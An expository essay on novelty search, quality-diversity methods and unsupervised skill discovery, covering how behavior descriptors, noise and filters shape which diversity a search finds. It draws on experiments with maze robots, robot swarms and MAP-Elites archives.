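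In *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen estimate that about 30% of the closed hard maze is irrelevant, meaning that a robot never has to cross it to reach the goal, compared with 99.5% of an unbounded maze of their own. Woolley and Stanley (2013) acknowledge the limitation in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, writing that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains."

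### A descriptor with 400 numbers

A space of behaviors can be too large even when it has few dimensions. In the open maze, the descriptor had only two numbers, the coordinates of the robot's final position. Adding dimensions would seem to make the problem much worse, because the number of possible behaviors grows exponentially. If each number can take ten distinguishable values, two numbers allow 100 behaviors and 400 numbers allow 10⁴⁰⁰.

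Lehman and Stanley tested this in the closed maze. They recorded the robot's position at up to 200 evenly spaced moments, which gives a descriptor of up to 400 numbers, and ran novelty search 40 times with each descriptor length. Even with 400 numbers, the search consistently solved the maze and didn't need significantly more evaluations.

They credit the algorithm that evolved the robots' networks, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which starts with small networks and lets them grow. A small network can produce a simple policy, such as following a wall, while an erratic path that follows no rule usually requires a complicated network. The search should therefore find policies that use the maze's regularities before it reaches the vast number of erratic ones.

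This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because every run used NEAT. Gomes and colleagues later compared NEAT with a simple genetic algorithm that evolves the 232 connection weights of a network whose structure never changes. At their best settings, the two did about equally well with novelty search across six mazes. So novelty search doesn't need growing networks in general, but it might when the descriptor is long, since this comparison used only the final position as the descriptor.

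Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, suggest another explanation, which is that the 400 numbers are highly correlated. Suppose every robot drives in a straight line from the same starting point, each at its own constant speed. Two robots that finish a distance D apart are D/2 apart halfway through and D/4 apart a quarter of the way through. Adding up the squared distances at all 200 moments gives

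total = D² × (1² + 2² + … + 200²) / 200² ≈ 67.2 × D²

If every robot moves in a straight line at constant speed from the same starting point, a descriptor that records its position at 200 evenly spaced times has 400 numbers, but the two coordinates of the final position determine the rest. Compared with using the final position alone, this longer descriptor multiplies every squared distance between robots by about 67.2, so selection picks the same robots. Real paths bend, but a robot can't move far between two recordings and walls limit where it can go, so the 400 numbers still don't vary independently.

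To test their explanation, Kistemaker and Whiteson ran novelty search 70 times per maze with each of two descriptors, the final position alone and eight positions along the path. They also measured how strongly the final position correlated with the seven earlier ones. The correlation was high in the hard maze, where the longer descriptor did no harm, and lower in the medium maze, where the longer descriptor slowed the search. Lehman and Stanley had tested long descriptors only in the hard maze.

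A third, star-shaped maze doesn't fit this pattern. Its correlation was 0.55, only slightly higher than in the medium maze, but the longer descriptor did much better than the final position in the star maze. Kistemaker and Whiteson also don't rule out that NEAT helps. Small networks may produce simpler paths, whose positions correlate more strongly. If so, the two explanations partly overlap.

### When extra dimensions do hurt

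Independent numbers affect the distance between candidates very differently from positions along a path. Suppose a descriptor has one meaningful number between 0 and 1 and 100 independent random ones drawn uniformly from the same range. The squared difference between two such random values averages 1/6, so together the 100 random numbers add about 16.7 to the squared distance between two candidates, with a standard deviation of about 2, while the meaningful number adds at most 1.

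Suppose one pair of candidates differs as much as possible in the meaningful number, by 1, and another pair doesn't differ in it at all. The second pair will still be farther apart overall about 36% of the time. Most meaningful differences are much smaller than 1, so they affect the ranking even less.

If the random numbers change at every evaluation, selection is nearly random. If offspring inherit them, the population spreads out along those numbers, and candidates can keep scoring as novel without any change in the number that matters.

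Kistemaker and Whiteson built an artificial task in which candidates inherited irrelevant behavior from their parents. Each candidate consisted of four points on a 100-by-100 grid, all starting in one corner, and mutation moved every point by up to three cells in each direction. The goal was to get the first point to the opposite corner, and the other three had no effect on success. When the descriptor contained only the first point, novelty search needed 63,440 evaluations on average. With two irrelevant points added, 21 of 70 runs hadn't succeeded after 2 million evaluations, and with all three added, 29 hadn't. The three irrelevant points added only six numbers to the descriptor, but they harmed the search in a way that hundreds of correlated numbers had not in the maze.

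High-dimensional spaces pose another difficulty, called the concentration of distances. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) point out in *BR-NS* that for many distributions of points, the ratio between the distances to the nearest and farthest neighbors approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. The table shows how this happens when the points' coordinates are all independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

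| Independent numbers | Average squared distance | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 84% |
| 10 | 1.67 | 0.62 | 37% |
| 100 | 16.7 | 1.97 | 12% |
| 400 | 66.7 | 3.94 | 6% |

The average squared distance between random behaviors grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. If all behaviors are about equally far apart, all candidates get similar novelty scores. *Full Domain Analysis in Fluid Dynamics* (2025) notes that this effect appears even with few dimensions.

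Similar scores needn't be a problem, because an algorithm that selects the top-ranked candidates can use tiny differences in score, as long as they are meaningful. The effect also depends on how many dimensions vary. For the robots that drive in straight lines, the ratio of nearest to farthest distance is the same whether 400 numbers or two describe their behavior. Salehi and colleagues leave the question of how much concentration harms novelty search to future work.

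Comparing each candidate with an archive of earlier behaviors gets slower as the archive grows, so experimenters often cap its size. In the closed hard maze, Lehman and Stanley capped it at 250 behaviors, discarding the oldest, and novelty search still solved the maze in all 40 runs. Salehi and colleagues tried caps of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 on a simulated four-legged robot with a 32-number descriptor (16 positions along its path). They saved past populations and recalculated their novelty later in the search. The novelty fell at first, as it should, but then rose again, in one case above its original value. A capped archive can therefore reward the search for returning to behaviors it has already explored.

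Salehi and colleagues replaced the archive with a version of RND that takes behavior descriptors instead of observations. Past behaviors then mostly stayed familiar, though the evidence is thin, with three runs per setting. The rise in novelty also did little visible harm, because every method found a solution within the first hundred generations, helped by a task reward for reaching three marked areas.

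### Robot swarms and the charging station

The clearest case of a descriptor misdirecting the search involves a descriptor with only four numbers. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (Gomes, Urbano and Christensen, 2013) used NEAT to evolve controllers for groups of simulated robots on two tasks.

In the easier task, seven scattered robots had to gather in one place. One descriptor recorded the robots' average distance from the center of the group every 5 seconds, for a total of 50 numbers. Another recorded the number of separate clusters at the same moments. Joining the two into a 100-number descriptor improved the results slightly. The numbers were correlated in time, since robots can't cross the arena instantly, and the two halves also depended on each other, since a group in many clusters is necessarily spread out.

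In the harder task, five robots had to share a charging station that held one robot at a time. A robot started with 1,000 units of energy and used at least 5 per second, so without charging it would run out of energy within 200 seconds, before the 250-second simulation ended. Fitness-based search did very well in 10 of 30 runs and found nothing useful in another 10. In some of the failed runs, it had settled on robots that hardly moved. These robots lasted a little longer by saving energy, but were less likely to find the station.

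Novelty search succeeded consistently when its descriptor contained only the number of survivors and their average energy. Its best solutions usually kept four or five robots alive. Gomes and colleagues then added the robots' average speed and their average distance from the station, and the results became significantly worse. The search tried many combinations of speed, distance and energy, but in almost all of them no more than one robot survived. Evolving robots that move a bit faster or stay a bit farther from the station is much easier than evolving five that take turns.

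These runs were still improving when they ended after 400 generations, so they might have caught up eventually. The comparison also favors the two-number descriptor, because the fitness function was built from nearly the same two quantities. Although novelty search did not use the task score, the descriptor the experimenters gave it specified which differences mattered for the task.

This result is evidence against relying on NEAT to protect novelty search from a vast behavior space. NEAT produced simple behaviors before complex ones in this experiment too, but the simple ones included a vast number of ways to drive around until the battery ran out.

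One remedy is to bring the task score back. Gomes and colleagues adopted a method that Cuccu and Gomez had proposed in 2011 after testing novelty search on a deceptive box-pushing task. That task had far more possible solutions than the mazes, and selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for fitness. A weighted sum did better than either:

score = (1 − ρ) × fitness + ρ × novelty

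Both terms are first rescaled to between 0 and 1 within the current population. With ρ = 0.75, the mixed score overcame most of the damage from the extra features in the charging task, and the search still found as broad a range of behaviors as before.

The best weighting of novelty against task score varies between tasks. Over the six mazes that Gomes, Mariano and Christensen used, equal weights worked significantly better than novelty alone, but a novelty weight of 75% brought little benefit. Woolley and Stanley object in principle to combining the two, because if the task score is deceptive, adding it back will mislead the search again.

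Even so, a task score can make a descriptor with many loosely relevant features usable. In *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014) used a program to generate descriptors from a formal description of each task. The descriptors contained 21 numbers each for the charging and gate-escape tasks and 27 for the chase task. Without NEAT, selecting for both novelty and fitness gave better results than selecting for fitness alone on all three tasks. Descriptors designed by hand did only slightly better on the charging and gate-escape tasks.

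They also tried weighting each feature by how much it revealed about fitness. This improved the solutions significantly only in the charging task. The weighting also depends on the task score being informative. If a stepping stone differs from other behaviors in a feature that doesn't yet affect fitness, that difference counts for less.

### When merging behaviors helps

The opposite danger is a descriptor that leaves out too much. It then treats different behaviors as the same, which Lehman and Stanley call conflation. Every descriptor conflates some behaviors, and this helps make novelty search practical, because a vast number of different networks drive a robot to the same spot.

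To test how well novelty search works when it treats different behaviors as the same, they laid grids over the closed maze and described each robot only by the square it stopped in. They tried 24 grids, from 2 by 2 squares to about 17 million by 17 million, and ran novelty search 40 times on each. Only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. The 4-by-4 grid did worst, averaging about 117,000 evaluations, roughly three times as many as with exact positions.

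Coarse squares cause little trouble because they merge only neighboring places. A robot that reaches a new part of the maze still counts as different, and the search can continue from there. The fitness value made a much worse descriptor (11 of 40 runs) because it also merges places that are far apart. A robot stuck in a dead end counts as the same as one on the correct route that is equally far from the goal. If the search has already found many robots in the dead end, the robot on the correct route gets hardly any credit for novelty, and the search can lose a stepping stone.

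Kistemaker and Whiteson separated the effect of the space's size from the effect of which behaviors are merged. In one version of their grid task, a single point has to travel from one corner to the opposite corner. They folded the grid along the diagonal from start to goal, treating each cell as identical to its mirror image. This merged cells that are equally far from the goal, such as those reached by going right first and those reached by going up first. The average number of evaluations fell from 63,440 to 27,427.

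Folding along the other diagonal leaves a space of the same size, but only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. This fold places the goal on top of the start, so reaching the goal looks the same as staying at the start. Once a point crosses the middle of the grid, every cell it enters looks like one the search has already visited.

Kistemaker and Whiteson's rule is that merging candidates helps if they looked different before but their descendants are about equally likely to reach any given level of fitness. Merging candidates that already looked similar gains nothing, because novelty search wasn't wasting much effort on telling them apart. In their experiments, grouping neighboring cells into larger squares never made the search faster, and it made the search slower once the squares were too large for a single mutation to cross, because the search inside each square was then random.

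The rule may also explain why the star maze was an exception. Many robots there got stuck in narrow corridors, so very different paths led to nearly the same final position. Kistemaker and Whiteson speculate that a robot's whole path was a better predictor of its descendants' prospects than its final position.

In the charging task, conflation somewhat reduced the variety of solutions. One of the most interesting good strategies was for a robot to charge, move a short distance away and wait there almost motionless to save energy. The search found this strategy less often with the two-number descriptor, which left out speed. Including speed had led the search away from survival, but it also helped the search find this strategy.

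Nobody can apply the rule exactly in advance, because calculating a candidate's prospects requires knowing the fitness of all its possible descendants, and anyone who knew that would already have the solution. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the original problem. The designer of a novelty search still needs to know which differences between behaviors are worth exploring, even without knowing which behaviors lead to the goal.

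### Longer and learned descriptors

Recent work often comes from quality-diversity, a family of evolutionary methods that keep the best-performing candidate found for each kind of behavior. The standard method, MAP-Elites, divides the descriptor space into a grid and keeps one candidate per cell. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid of 10,000 cells can divide each of four dimensions into ten intervals, but dividing each of sixteen dimensions in two would take 65,536 cells.

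Novelty search needs no grid, and *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) combines it with competition between candidates that behave alike. Its experiments repeat the test of increasingly long paths, using a robot in a maze. MAP-Elites got worse as the descriptor grew, because more and more of its cells represented paths that no robot could follow. Dominated Novelty Search held up well because it adapts to the behaviors candidates can currently reach.

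The method did less well on a standard benchmark in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025), which used descriptors of 4, 8 and 16 numbers. It was among the methods that did much worse than those using gradients, which show how a small change to a candidate would change its descriptor. This is compatible with the maze result, because the maze experiment compared the method with a grid and used long descriptors that were again positions along a path. Gradients direct a search toward new behaviors, whereas ordinary novelty search depends on a mutation happening to produce one.

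A network can also learn the descriptor, so nobody has to choose the features. In *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025), a network turns videos of simulated swarms into lists of numbers, and novelty search looks for swarms whose lists differ from all earlier ones, without using a task score. At the end, the program sorts the results into clusters and shows the user one example of each, and the user decides which are interesting.

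More learned dimensions bring more variety, but the average quality of the candidates may fall. *AutoQD* (2025) varied the length of a learned descriptor from one to four numbers for a simulated two-legged walker. Diversity rose with each added number, while the average task score fell. The paper's explanation starts from the assumption that a fixed share of the values of each number is good. If that share is one half, then half of all behaviors are good with one number, 6% with four, and 0.0015% with sixteen. (The test used only three runs, and the paper adds that the optimizer may simply find a smaller space easier to search.)

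The space a program searches can also matter, apart from the descriptor it uses to compare behaviors. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) searches over 50 numbers that select behaviors from a pretrained model, whereas conventional methods search over about 20,000 network parameters. In an ant-robot maze and a block-moving task, the conventional methods found almost nothing, while the new method did well. It also outperformed another method that searches a compact space. The paper concludes that the richness of the behaviors in the space matters more than the number of dimensions.

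### The case that novelty runs out

Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search need not wander forever. A behavior loses its value as similar ones accumulate, so trivial variants should run out, provided there aren't too many of them. Lehman and Stanley argue that the domain usually limits their number. A two-legged robot, for example, can only move in ways that its body and the laws of physics allow.

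Their walking experiment supports this. Its descriptor had 30 numbers, which recorded the position of the robot's center of mass once a second for 15 seconds. If the robot fell, they repeated the position of the fall for the remaining seconds. A robot that falls after two seconds can therefore differ from other early fallers in only a few ways, which soon run out, while one that stays up can vary its position for the full 15 seconds.

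The argument also holds in the closed maze, where walls limit where a robot can go. It fails in the open maze. Physics still applies there and the time limit keeps the reachable area finite, but the area is too large for the search to fill within a practical number of evaluations. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge this, and they expect similar trouble in pattern classification, where no walls or physics limit what a program can do.

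Novelty search can fail even in a small, bounded space. All four features in the charging task ran from 0 to 1, but the search still neglected survival because the other features were easier to vary. The argument holds only if the easy variations run out before the computing budget does and the remaining behaviors are the useful ones.

Changing novelty scores can also send the search back into areas it has already explored, as Doncieux, Laflaquière and colleagues describe in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*. Novelty search may also have dead ends of its own, although Lehman and Stanley call it immune to local optima. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) proposes the name "dissimila" for candidates whose offspring rarely do anything new, and suggests that they may hold up novelty search much as local optima hold up a search for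 fitness.

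## Trivial and accidental differences that count as diversity

A robot that leaves a maze at a new angle does reach a new place, but programs can also score as diverse when their behaviors differ by amounts too small to matter, or only because of one unusual measurement.

### A millimeter is enough

The tiny differences show up in skill discovery, a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent practices many behaviors without a task reward so that it can use them later. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced its best-known method, DIAYN, which works as follows:

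1. At the start of an episode, the program draws a skill label at random and gives it to the agent, which keeps it until the episode ends.
2. The agent chooses actions based on the label as well as the current state.
3. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state the agent visits and guesses the label.
4. The agent's reward depends on the probability q that the discriminator gives to the correct label, compared with the probability p of drawing that label.
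5. The discriminator trains to guess better, and the agent trains to make its label easier to guess.

reward = log q − log p

With two equally likely labels, p is ½. If the discriminator gives both labels equal probability, q is also ½ and the reward is 0. If it gives the correct label a probability of 1, the reward reaches its maximum of log 1 − log ½, or about 0.69.

Suppose a robot on a track stands still when given label 1 and moves one millimeter to the right when given label 2. A network that receives the exact position can learn to tell the two behaviors apart every time, so the agent earns the full reward of 0.69 per step. Moving 10 meters with label 2 would earn no more and would be harder to learn.

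Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishable skills may differ only slightly. To address this, they add a bonus for acting as randomly as possible. If the random actions spread each skill's position evenly over a range of 10 millimeters, the discriminator can only guess between two skills where their ranges overlap.

| Distance between skills | Reward with exact positions | Reward with positions spread over 10 mm |
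|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 mm | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| 10 mm | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 m | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The randomness pushes the skills apart only until their ranges no longer overlap. How far apart they end up depends on how much the random actions affect the state.

DIAYN rewards an agent when a discriminator can infer its skill label from the states it visits. This sometimes produces quite varied movement. A simulated two-legged cheetah learned to run forward and backward and do flips, and a four-legged ant learned to jump and walk in curves. But *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) found that a version of DIAYN with continuous labels only taught the ant to strike different poses on the spot. The discriminator could identify the label from the ant's joint angles, so the ant had no reason to walk. Researchers had often avoided this problem by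 showing the discriminator only the robot's coordinates, which means deciding by hand which differences count.

### Rewarding distance

Park and colleagues proposed a method called LSD that rewards the agent for how far it travels. The label z is now a direction, and a network φ turns each state into a list of numbers:

reward = (φ(next state) − φ(current state)) · z

The network could inflate this reward by scaling up its outputs, so a constraint prevents φ from placing two states farther apart than they really are. On the track, moving a millimeter in the right direction earns at most 0.001, and moving 10 meters earns at most 10. The step rewards add up to the difference between the last state and the first, so going back and forth earns nothing. LSD covered more of the state space than DIAYN and other earlier methods in five simulated robot environments.

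The agent can still choose the easiest way to cover distance. LSD adds up changes in all the numbers describing a state, whatever they stand for. Turning a joint by one radian counts as a distance of 1, while pushing a block 10 centimeters counts as 0.1. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found that in three tasks with a robot arm and an object, LSD and DIAYN agents waved the arm around and ignored the object. LSD had moved objects in earlier experiments, but only when researchers limited it to information about the object.

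Their own method, CSD, makes a change count for more if it is rare under the agent's current skills. For a single number, the distance is

distance = (change − expected change)² / usual variance of the change

Suppose the expected change is zero, the arm's position typically varies by 10 centimeters per step, and the block's by 1 millimeter. Moving the arm 10 centimeters then counts as 1, and pushing the block 1 centimeter counts as 100. Once the agent pushes the block often enough that the block's position typically varies by a centimeter, the same push counts as 1, and the agent has to find something else hard to do.

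In a simulated kitchen with 13 possible tasks, such as opening a microwave, CSD's skills accomplished 10 on average, compared with 4 for DIAYN's and 2 for LSD's. The distance measure first favored moving the sliding cabinet, then lifting the kettle, and later opening the microwave, as the agent mastered each task.

CSD's formula measures how unusual a change is, which is a poor guide to how useful it is. An agent could presumably score well by flinging objects around. Park and colleagues note that CSD may miss skills that involve slow movement, because it still gives larger changes a higher reward.

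METRA, another method from 2023, measures distance in time. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026), which still uses this objective, describes φ as changing by at most 1 between consecutive states. So two states can be far apart only if getting from one to the other takes many steps. Waving an arm soon stops earning reward, but any sufficiently long process counts as covering distance. Turning a dial through 100 positions, one per step, could earn as much as crossing a room in 100 steps.

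### Asking a language model what counts

Rho, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Guided Skill Discovery* that all these measures are proxies for differences in meaning. In their method, LGSD, a language model describes each state, following a prompt from the user. A second model turns each description into a vector, and the distance between two states is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. If two states get the same description, the distance is zero, however much the robot's joints have moved.

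"Language Guided Skill Discovery" (LGSD) tested its method on a robot arm that started as far from an object as possible. The prompt told the language model to describe the distance between the arm and the object until the object moved, and then only how far the object had moved. LGSD's skills moved the object half a meter on average, five times as far as the next-best method's. LSD, CSD and METRA also moved the object in this test, so LSD's failures in the earlier arm tasks don't carry over to every setup.

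The prompt probably explains much of LGSD's success, because it comes close to stating the task, while the other methods received the full state and no hint that the object mattered. An agent trained with LGSD can also earn a reward for any change that makes the model phrase its description differently, even if the meaning is the same. Rho and colleagues call the language distance a proxy for semantic difference.

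Later work has mostly added more outside information about what a skill should look like. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) has the agent imitate reference data and find variations on it, and in *SCALAR* (2026) a language model proposes the skills directly. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) is designed to find skills that change particular parts of the state with few side effects. The agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) learns its skills while working on the task, so the task influences which skills it finds.

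*Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025) shows how much designers may still have to specify. To get a robot to crawl, the researchers made the diversity reward depend on body height. They also found that too much noise in the robot's observations made training unstable by hiding the differences between skills, so the agent learned its skills with little noise first and practiced with more afterward. Pure static also earns a DIAYN agent no reward, because it looks the same whichever skill label the agent is given.

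### How a lucky run fills an empty cell

Noise can make quality-diversity methods record differences that don't exist. MAP-Elites keeps the fittest candidate found for each cell of its grid. It measures a new candidate's fitness and descriptor in a single run and never retests a stored candidate.

Suppose the descriptor is where a robot stops, each cell is a meter wide, and the search produces 50 robots that all stop at 2.5 meters on average. Their stopping points vary from run to run and are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 meter. A given robot has only a 6% chance of landing in the cell between 4 and 5 meters, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does is about 96%. The other cells between 0 and 5 meters are at least as easy to reach, so the archive will most likely show five different behaviors, although all the robots behave the same. If each of the five were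 tested many times, their average stopping points would all be around 2.5 meters, and the archive would keep only one of them.

Averaging four runs per robot before storing it would halve the standard deviation and cut the chance of filling the farthest cell from 96% to about 7%. But it requires four times as many runs, and a search that tries thousands of such robots will still sometimes fill that cell by chance.

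Keeping the best candidate makes the problem worse once a cell is full. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that walks on four legs while a faulty sensor registers only three. The robot is placed in the cell for three-legged walkers, and because it is faster than any real three-legged walker, none of them can replace it. Similarly, a candidate that gets a lucky fitness measurement stays until a better or luckier one replaces it.

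Deep-Grid, a method designed for noisy problems, keeps many candidates in each cell and lets newcomers replace them regardless of fitness. This removes lucky candidates from cells where reliable ones keep arriving. In the cell between 4 and 5 meters, though, every newcomer would be just as lucky as the one it replaced. Consistent with this, Flageat and colleagues found that Deep-Grid struggled when the noise in the descriptor was large compared with the size of the cells.

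### The likeness to the noisy TV

A noisy archive, like a noisy TV, favors whatever varies most. A robot that always stops within a few centimeters of 2.5 meters can fill only one cell, while a less reliable robot could land in any of five. Engebråten, Moen and colleagues (2020) suggest in *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* that MAP-Elites has this bias. They tested some of their stored controllers 1,000 times each and found that, for controllers at the edge of the archive, the recorded behavior was often at the edge of the controller's own range.

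Prediction error rewards noise itself, so an agent watching a noisy TV keeps earning reward for as long as the TV is on. An archive instead rewards differences in behavior, and noise can make a behavior look different when it isn't. An empty cell can be filled only once, and after that a candidate needs higher fitness to get in. Measuring a candidate repeatedly also shows whether its result was luck.

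A curious agent in front of a noisy TV stops exploring, but a search with a noisy archive may keep finding real behaviors while false entries keep some of them out of the archive and make the collection look larger than it is.

### How much of the diversity survives

To measure the difference in size, Engebråten and colleagues evolved controllers for swarms of simulated drones that had to explore an area, maintain a communication network and locate a radio transmitter. The descriptor had one number for each job, and the archive had 10,000 cells. They ran searches with 1, 5 or 10 evaluations per controller, then tested every stored controller another 100 times and sorted them into a new archive by their averages.

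| Evaluations during the search | Controllers in the archive | Left after re-testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 700 (23.8%) |
| 5 | 1,957 | 724 (37.0%) |
| 10 | 1,841 | 743 (40.4%) |

Fitness did not contribute to this loss, because the program calculated it from the controller's settings without noise. More than three-quarters of the apparent diversity in the first archive came from controllers placed in the wrong cells. Their average behavior duplicated that of other controllers, though they weren't necessarily bad. Running ten times as many simulations produced only 43 more distinct behaviors, but it made the original archive much less misleading.

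Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, compared methods on four simulated tasks. They added random noise to the measurements in the robot arm and six-legged robot tasks. In the other two, a two-legged walker and a four-legged ant started each run with slightly different joint positions and speeds. After each search, they re-tested every stored candidate 512 times and built a corrected archive from the medians. Earlier studies had used 50 re-tests, but in a trial with up to 16,384 re-tests, the estimates kept improving until about 512.

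Each corrected archive's score is the total fitness of its candidates. On the walker, MAP-Elites scored worse than a version that generated every candidate at random. MAP-Elites breeds new candidates from stored ones, so it keeps testing similar robots until one scores well by chance. Across the four tasks, it also overestimated its own score more than any other method, though on the ant the random version wasn't significantly better.

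Luck can also distort comparisons between tasks. In *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022) removed the random starting positions from four walking tasks. The baseline methods then scored lower on the ant task, and they suggest that randomness had helped the search explore. But those scores came from single evaluations, so the version with random starts may just have contained more candidates that scored well by luck.

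The obvious fix is to evaluate each candidate many times before storing it. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) runs 50 episodes per candidate, so 1,000 candidates take 50,000 episodes. Flageat and Cully found that a fixed number of repeats worked surprisingly badly. On the six-legged robot and the ant, it did no better than ordinary MAP-Elites with the same number of evaluations. They think it rejects early walkers that often fall over but could have led to better ones. Their own methods, which let such candidates in and re-test the whole archive every generation, worked best on the ant, while Deep-Grid was generally the best on the other three tasks.

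### Making behaviors repeatable

Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, call the uncorrected collections "illusory archives." They corrected theirs by re-testing each candidate 1,024 times, and also estimated how often each candidate lands in its own cell. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of cells hit when every candidate is run once. Each archive below had 1,024 cells.

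| Method | Arm | Ant | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 319 | 13 | 20 |
| MAP-Elites with 32 evaluations per candidate | 254 | 33 | 124 |
| ARIA, starting from a MAP-Elites archive | 653 | 454 | 562 |

Even after correction, someone who ran the whole MAP-Elites collection for the ant could expect only about 13 robots to end up where the archive listed them. Averaging didn't help on the arm, where the noise is the same for every candidate.

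ARIA, a method from Grillotti and colleagues, takes a finished archive and adjusts each candidate, first to land in its cell as often as possible and then to have high fitness. Even when all candidates are equally noisy, this can help by moving a candidate's average toward the middle of its cell. ARIA then works outward from the filled cells to the empty ones. It increased the coverage of the corrected archives by at least 50% on every task, and its ant archive covered more cells than the illusory one. This took up to 430 million evaluations, but the other methods in the table were allowed the same number.

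Flageat and colleagues designed Extract-ME to need less computation. It uses a quarter of its evaluations to re-test stored candidates. With 128 evaluations per generation, for example, 96 go to new candidates and 32 to old ones. The program removes the old candidates from the archive, adds the new measurements to their records, and has them compete again for the cells that match their updated estimates. Each cell holds up to eight candidates, so there is usually a replacement if one moves to another cell.

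The Extract-ME experiments used the same four kinds of robot, with separate arm tasks for noise in the fitness and noise in the descriptor, and again corrected the archives with 512 re-tests. Extract-ME at least matched the best existing method on each task and beat all of them on the ant. Re-testing the entire archive was impossible on two of the tasks because a single round would have used more than the 1,024 evaluations available per generation. Adding Extract-ME's kind of re-testing to PGA-MAP-Elites, a method that also uses reinforcement learning, improved its corrected scores on three walking tasks without extra evaluations.

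Extract-ME estimates a candidate's average behavior but doesn't favor candidates that behave consistently. Suppose a robot stops at 1 meter in half of its runs and at 9 meters in the other half. An archive based on averages would store it in the cell for 5 meters, where it never stops. Flageat and Cully mention a related weakness of their medians, which can describe a behavior very different from anything the candidate does.

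Rewarding consistency would catch this robot, but consistency is also a proxy. On the walker, the ARIA archive in the table had a total fitness of 81, compared with 186 for a simpler method that averaged 32 evaluations and penalized variation. Grillotti and colleagues attribute ARIA's low score partly to its poor starting archive, and a version that started from a single fast walker reached 248. Flageat and colleagues note that a robot can be more consistent by standing still than by moving. A descriptor based on the robot's final position limits this shortcut, because all robots that never leave the start fall in the same cell.

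## Filters on which novelty counts

Repeated testing removes differences that aren't real, but a robot can behave in a reliably new way and still be useless. Screening out such robots requires judging which differences matter. That judgment can come from a rule the experimenter writes, a trained network or a person, and a search can exploit any of these.

### A pass mark for reproduction

Lehman and Stanley (2010), in *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, proposed minimal criteria novelty search. The experimenter sets a criterion, candidates that miss it may not reproduce, and the rest compete on novelty as usual. They took the idea from biology, where every successful organism must survive and reproduce, and evolution keeps finding new ways to do so.

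In the unenclosed maze, where novelty search got stuck exploring the empty area outside, the criterion could be that a robot must stop inside the walls. A robot that drove out of the maze at a new angle would then leave no offspring, however novel its final position. In two maze experiments by Lehman and Stanley, the method evolved solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or fitness-based search.

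A criterion requires fewer assumptions than a fitness function because it only has to be right about which candidates to exclude. A fitness function ranks all candidates, so a misleading one can distort every choice of parents. However, a criterion doesn't reward candidates for doing more than passing. In the charging-station task, novelty search found countless ways to drive around until the batteries ran out. If the criterion were that at least one of the five robots survives, a swarm could meet it with one survivor and then earn novelty by varying the speed of the other four.

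Requiring four survivors would close that loophole, but probably no swarm in the first generation would pass. If one random controller in 10,000 meets a criterion, a starting population of 250 has about a 2.5% chance of containing one that does. Until some candidate passes, the algorithm cannot choose parents on merit. The experimenter may therefore have to evolve a passing candidate by other means and start the search from it.

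Gomes and colleagues used the task score as the criterion instead of writing one by hand. Their progressive version starts with the lowest possible threshold and raises it as the population's scores improve. This avoids the problem of the first generation, but it can bring deception back. Suppose a dead end lies 2 meters from the goal, and the only open route passes through a spot 6 meters from the goal. Once the threshold requires robots to finish within 5 meters, robots that finish in the dead end can reproduce, but robots that finish at the 6-meter spot can't.

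*Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, a later method, instead drops the novelty score and relies on a constraint like the one in nature, where an organism only has to survive long enough to reproduce. The search has no novelty score to inflate, but its results then depend entirely on the constraint.

### Competition among neighbors

Quality-diversity methods rank candidates by a task score, but only against others that behave similarly. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) traces this to novelty search with local competition, the first such method. It rewards a candidate for being novel and for outperforming its nearest neighbors in behavior.

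Suppose the four-legged walkers in a population reach 3 meters per second, and the three-legged ones reach 0.8 and 1.0. A new three-legged walker that reaches 1.2 would rank poorly against the whole population, but local competition keeps it because it is faster than the other three-legged walkers. Pugh and colleagues argue that mixing novelty with a single population-wide score, as in a weighted sum, concentrates the effort to improve quality wherever performance is already highest.

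Local competition improves each kind of behavior, whether or not that kind is worth having. Pugh and colleagues say explicitly that quality-diversity treats all parts of the behavior space as equally important. In the charging task, it would look for the longest-lived swarm at every combination of speed and distance from the station, including combinations where no swarm can live long.

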